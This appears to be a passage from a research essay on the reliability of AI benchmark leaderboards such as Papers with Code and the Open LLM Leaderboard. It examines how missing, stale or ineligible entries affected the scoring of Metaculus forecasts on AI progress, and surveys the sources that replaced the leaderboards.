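Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, examined 1,045 leaderboards that included models with at least a billion parameters. More than half of these, 566, were on Papers with Code. Across the whole set, 644 leaderboards collected scores from papers or outside contributors. These included nearly all the Papers with Code leaderboards, which leaves only about 80 among the other 479. The operators of most of the remaining leaderboards ran the models themselves.

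Those leaderboards had faults despite central testing. The team confirmed 476 problems, nearly all on GitHub or Hugging Face, and no operator disputed any of them. The HELM Classic leaderboard, for example, showed the same ranking table twice. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested open models centrally, complained of failed evaluations, outdated scores and wrongly labelled models.

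Almost none of the tables on Papers with Code named a maintainer, but unlike other leaderboards, they were open to editing, so Zhao and colleagues corrected 45 of them themselves. This count of repairs doesn't show what share of the tables had faults. They also credit the site with linking its models to a source by default, which only about half of the GitHub leaderboards and two thirds of those on Hugging Face did. There were exceptions, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which tops the MATH table without a paper.

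The leaderboard could have checked scores without rerunning the models. MathVista, a benchmark for mathematics with images, asks contributors for the model's answers as well as its score, so that the organisers can mark the answers again. This takes far fewer resources than running the model and would catch scoring errors, but it would not catch a contributor who had trained on the test questions or picked the best of 20 runs.

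The best defence of author-reported tables is their breadth. Collecting a published number takes a few minutes, while testing a model requires working code, processors or paid access, and staff to fix whatever breaks. Even Sotabench, which came from the site's own team, covered only eight benchmarks at launch. Larger projects have also stopped. In March 2025, burtenshaw described the Open LLM Leaderboard on Hugging Face as "completed, retired, dead", and HELM stopped adding evaluations on 1 June 2026.

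This is a good argument for collecting thousands of reported results, particularly for research methods that no central tester would have picked, but a weaker one for leaving the records unchecked. The surviving ImageNet curve depends on five rows, so a tester could have checked those, at least where the developers had released a working model, and skipped the other 21.

It may already be too late to check scores for closed models. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that its tests may stop working as companies change their services and retire old models. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer reproduce a disputed score from 2023, even if they know the exact prompt.

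## Forecasts settled on the leaderboards and the sources that replaced them

A forecasting question depends on one number on a fixed date, so a single missing or wrong leaderboard row can change which forecasts are scored as correct. Forecasting platforms try to prevent disputes with resolution criteria, which fix in advance the source and value that settle a question. Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, collected many forecasts on the kind of benchmark that Papers with Code tracked.

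### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. The tournament that followed offered $50,000 in prizes and had three rounds of about 30 questions, each round with a longer time horizon than the last (Metaculus, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

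Prieto measured bias by how much probability the forecasters had placed on outcomes less advanced than the real one. If forecasts are unbiased, this probability averages 50% over many questions. Across the 32 benchmark questions, it averages 63%. The result beat the median forecast on 20 questions, equalled it on one and fell short on 11. The questions cover only 11 benchmarks and two composite indices, mostly at two or three dates each, so they are not 32 independent tests.

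A few cases give an idea of the size of the misses:

| Benchmark and date | Middle half of the forecast | Median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, January 2022 | 57.6–62.1 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Cityscapes, June 2021 | 83.3–83.4 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| WikiText-103, January 2022 (lower is better) | 15.3–15.8 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| WikiSQL, June 2021 | 87.8–88.2 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| WikiSQL, February 2023 | 90.5–92.7 | 91.6 | 87.8 |

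COCO tests how well a program draws boxes around objects, and Cityscapes tests how well it labels the pixels of street scenes. WikiText-103 measures perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. WikiSQL tests how well a program turns questions into database queries.

Prieto saw no unusual jump in 2021 on the Papers with Code chart for COCO and could not explain why forecasters had missed so badly. Other cases are easier to explain. For COCO in June 2021, forecasters expected almost no change, and a new paper beat the record about a month after forecasting closed. They seem to have taken a few quiet months as a sign that the record would stand. Forecasters' ranges were also far too narrow. Only 10 of the 32 results fell in the middle half of the forecast, compared with the roughly 16 expected if the ranges had been well judged.

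Most of the questions resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about how people forecast now. Forecasts for 2025 missed in both directions, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 88%, but the result was 81%. Forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

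### How bad data could have produced the finding

The tournament was not settled entirely on Papers with Code. For Cityscapes in June 2021, Prieto found that neither the settled value nor the starting record given in the question matched the site, though somebody may have changed the table in the meantime. For WikiText-103, the fine print restricted how an eligible model could be trained, and Papers with Code listed models that broke the restriction. Forecasters found it hard to work out the eligible record.

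Missing records lower the settled value, which makes forecasters look less pessimistic than they were. That would strengthen Prieto's finding, but it assumes that the starting record was right. Suppose that the table trails the real record by *L*₀ points when people make their forecasts and by *L*₁ points when the question falls due. Then

apparent gain = real gain + *L*₀ − *L*₁

A constant lag in updating the table doesn't affect the measured gain. If the lag grows, the table understates the gain, which hides underestimation by forecasters. But if a volunteer adds a missing older result while the question is open, forecasters who started from the table will look too pessimistic even if they predicted the real gain exactly.

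A bad starting figure may also explain most of the community's one-point miss on Cityscapes. The community's forecast stayed below the record on Papers with Code the whole time the question was open, which suggests that people trusted the figure in the question. Dropping all three Cityscapes questions only lowers the 63% average to 61%, so the general finding doesn't depend on them.

Ineligible entries have the opposite effect. If Metaculus had accepted a WikiText-103 model that broke the training rule, the settled perplexity would have been lower and the forecasters' error would have looked larger. Deleted entries are another risk. The last COCO question fell due in February 2023, shortly after a user complained of malicious deletions from that table. Metaculus settled it at 65.4, up from 63.3 a year earlier, so the deletions evidently didn't return the result to its earlier level.

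Metaculus resolved *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021) as ambiguous, probably because its wording, "average precision", could refer to either of COCO's separate scores for boxes and object outlines. A nearly identical question used "box average precision".

Sources disagree on some of the settled values. Prieto's data gives 123.71 for an image classification index in January 2022, just above the median forecast of 123.46, but Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) gives 121.13, which is below the forecast. Using the Metaculus value turns one of Prieto's 20 underestimates into an overestimate. For June 2021, Prieto's data gives 120.87 and that question's Metaculus page gives 118.29. The gap is 2.58 both times, so the likely cause is a revision to one shared input rather than two separate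 errors.

### Records that stopped moving

The WikiSQL record stayed at 87.8 from June 2021 to February 2023. Forecasters had expected 91.6. There could be at least three reasons: researchers tried and failed to beat the record, they lost interest in the benchmark, or someone published a better result that never reached the source used to settle the question.

The WikiSQL leaderboard would show the same flat line whether progress had stalled, researchers had moved on, or the table was stale. Later papers that report WikiSQL scores can distinguish these explanations. If there are many and none beats 87.8, progress stalled. If there are hardly any, researchers had moved on, and if any of them has a higher score, the table was stale.

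The SQuAD 2.0 record also stayed at 90.94 on all three of the tournament's dates. The benchmark's organisers run the official ranking themselves, so a volunteer forgetting to add a result is a less likely explanation there. The WikiText-103 perplexity record stayed at 14.8 from January 2022 to February 2023, possibly because of the eligibility rule. The 2023 question excluded models with extra training data, and the leading language models of that period trained on huge amounts of web text.

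Two other questions, about the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, settled at 43,791 points, the lowest value forecasters could choose. Prieto calls that number "slightly fake". Leaving out those two questions and the 2023 WikiSQL question raises the average from 63% to 69%. If the records on these benchmarks were stale, forecasters underestimated progress by more than the published analysis found.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of plateau. A benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. It is stagnant when the top models cluster well below that score, in which case a new method may raise scores again. Both definitions require the scores of several leading models, so a table missing some of them could lead to the wrong diagnosis.

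### What users did about the faults

Five of the Metaculus benchmark questions due in February 2023 counted only models trained without extra data. This makes results more comparable, but someone has to check how each model was trained, and the Papers with Code flag for extra training data was unreliable. The restriction can also make a record appear to get worse. On One Billion Word, another perplexity test, a question at Metaculus (2021) has a record of 20.25 for January 2022, and the restricted Metaculus question has 20.321 for February 2023. This could happen if the earlier model used extra data, but Prieto's data has 20.25 for both dates.

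The tournament also asked about composite indices, which combined several benchmarks in one number. Five of the six index results fell in the middle half of the forecast, compared with only five of the 26 results on single benchmarks. One new paper or one neglected table affects an index less than it affects a single record, and forecasters also gave the indices wider ranges. Six questions on two indices are too few to be conclusive, but they don't show that forecasters generally underestimated progress. Some of the surprise on single benchmarks may therefore come from how unevenly records arrive.

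Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, relied on original papers. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports on forecasts he commissioned from the platform Hypermind for four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by 30 June 2022. The result was 50.3%, from a paper on Google's Minerva published that day. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier the forecasters would have been too optimistic. A small error in a leaderboard's date column could therefore have changed whether the forecast was judged too low or too high.

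A commenter on that post suggested using Papers with Code to see how fast scores usually rise on a new benchmark, but added that the site "has some missing data".

A year later, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, settled the MATH forecast at 69.6%, a result from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. That paper also reported a result about ten points higher, but it depended on training data that the rules did not allow, so copying the paper's best number into a table would have given the wrong answer.

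One reader then pointed to a newer paper in which GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code. Someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH replied that the forecasts were for models without a calculator, since many contest problems become easy if a program can try a thousand options. This restriction appeared in a comment under one Metaculus question, and the person who replied conceded that Steinhardt's own question might not include it. The 84.3% came too late to affect the 2023 result but mattered for the later deadlines.

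MMLU shows the benefit of using developers' announcements. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* accepts scores published in a paper or through a laboratory's official channels, and uses a leaderboard only to decide doubtful cases. The 2023 result was therefore GPT-4's 86.4%, which is missing from the surviving Papers with Code table.

Questions with clear rules can still resolve late. The final date in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was scheduled to resolve on 29 August 2025 but was still unresolved in October, and the MMLU question was still unresolved in November. The closure of Papers with Code can't be the main reason for the MMLU delay, because that question's primary sources were papers and company announcements. Barnett's (2021) separate MATH question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved smoothly at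 94.8% on 1 January 2025, against a community forecast of 95%.

Other analysts compiled their own records by hand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a now-archived programming notebook, organised results by problem and metric, and Papers with Code later imported them. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* combined benchmark scores with prize competitions and a reading of academic papers, and shared the data behind its charts.

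In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, Korzekwa used a 2015 paper to date when AI passed human accuracy and used Papers with Code only for later results, so the main finding doesn't depend on the leaderboard. The page's remark that progress continued more slowly up to 2020 is less certain, because missing records can make progress look slower than it was.

Hand-curated records also contain errors. For RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* gives an approximate record that was read from a graph by eye and covers only five of the tasks. The opposite approach is to accept errors in individual tables and average over many tables, as Ott's team did with its progress curves.

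### Where analysts get their scores now

Some sources still use the old Papers with Code data. Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024) charts top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is right. Our World in Data took the scores from Papers with Code on 23 July 2024, a year before the site closed, and processed them without re-running the models. Later changes to the site, whether vandalism or corrections, don't affect this copy.

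Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes more use of independent test runs. Its *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* assesses a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, using MathArena's test scores for two school mathematics competitions and Epoch's own for a third. A table names the tester for each competition, while Papers with Code had no field for this information. But these independent runs cover much less than the thousands of volunteer-filled tables on Papers with Code did.

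Live rankings suit forecasters because they leave less to interpret. Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) relied on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by its users' preferences. The question specified the ranking, the column and the time, about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 December 2025, so nobody had to search papers for a missing record. But users' preferences don't measure how many problems a chatbot can solve, and the question still depended on one organisation's web page, as forecasts settled on Papers with Code did.

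For their study of saturation, Akhtar and Reuel and their colleagues took 60 language-model benchmarks from the technical reports of major developers. They compared the spread among the top models on each one with the uncertainty of the measurement. To see why this matters, take a test with 500 questions on which models score about 90%. The margin of error for one score is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

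so a one-point lead is no evidence that the leader is better. By the team's index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and tests with private questions fared no better than public ones. Starting from developers' reports keeps the study close to the tests that leading companies use, but it leaves out any benchmark that they chose not to report. The team would like to monitor saturation continuously and names the quality of leaderboard data as the main obstacle.

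Several members of that team also worked on a possible remedy, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results and a community repository to hold them. A shared format makes it easier to combine results from different testers, but self-reported scores would still not be independent. The repository also needs contributors to keep adding results, as Papers with Code did.

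The relaunched Papers with Code comes closest to the original. Niels, the Hugging Face engineer behind it, says the reason for the relaunch was the old site's lack of maintenance, not the quality of its data. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and at launch Niels alone checked the results. The first entries came from prominent papers Niels already knew to be state of the art and from existing rankings for speech recognition and text search.

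The new site fixes some old faults. It accepts papers from outside the usual preprint server, keeps backups, and reports the harness used in coding tests (the software through which a model works on the task). Someone other than the person or program that entered a score also checks it. But most scores still come from the developers, and one reviewer can't cover what hundreds of volunteers did. Starting with famous papers may capture most records but miss those set by little-known groups.

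Competing successors have also appeared. CodeSOTA gives programs a dated, sourced "pick" for each task on request. Wizwand has at least six tables named simply "MMLU" under *Multi task language understanding*, with top scores from 77.6 to 99.7, so the name doesn't identify a single record. One of the tables still has GPT-4 in first place with 86.4.

Several questions in the old tournament, including those on the ImageNet record and both composite indices, are due to be settled on 13 December 2026 and will need one of these sources. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) has a median forecast of 204, compared with 128.94 in February 2023. To settle it, someone will have to find the current record on every benchmark in the index without Papers with Code, which used to list them together.

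The last WikiText-103 question is due on the same day. The best score in Papers With Code 2's *Language Modelling on WikiText-103*, which rebuilds the old table, is a perplexity of 13.11 from November 2023. An ensemble of models achieved it on the validation set, not the test set. Metaculus would have to check the paper before using the score.
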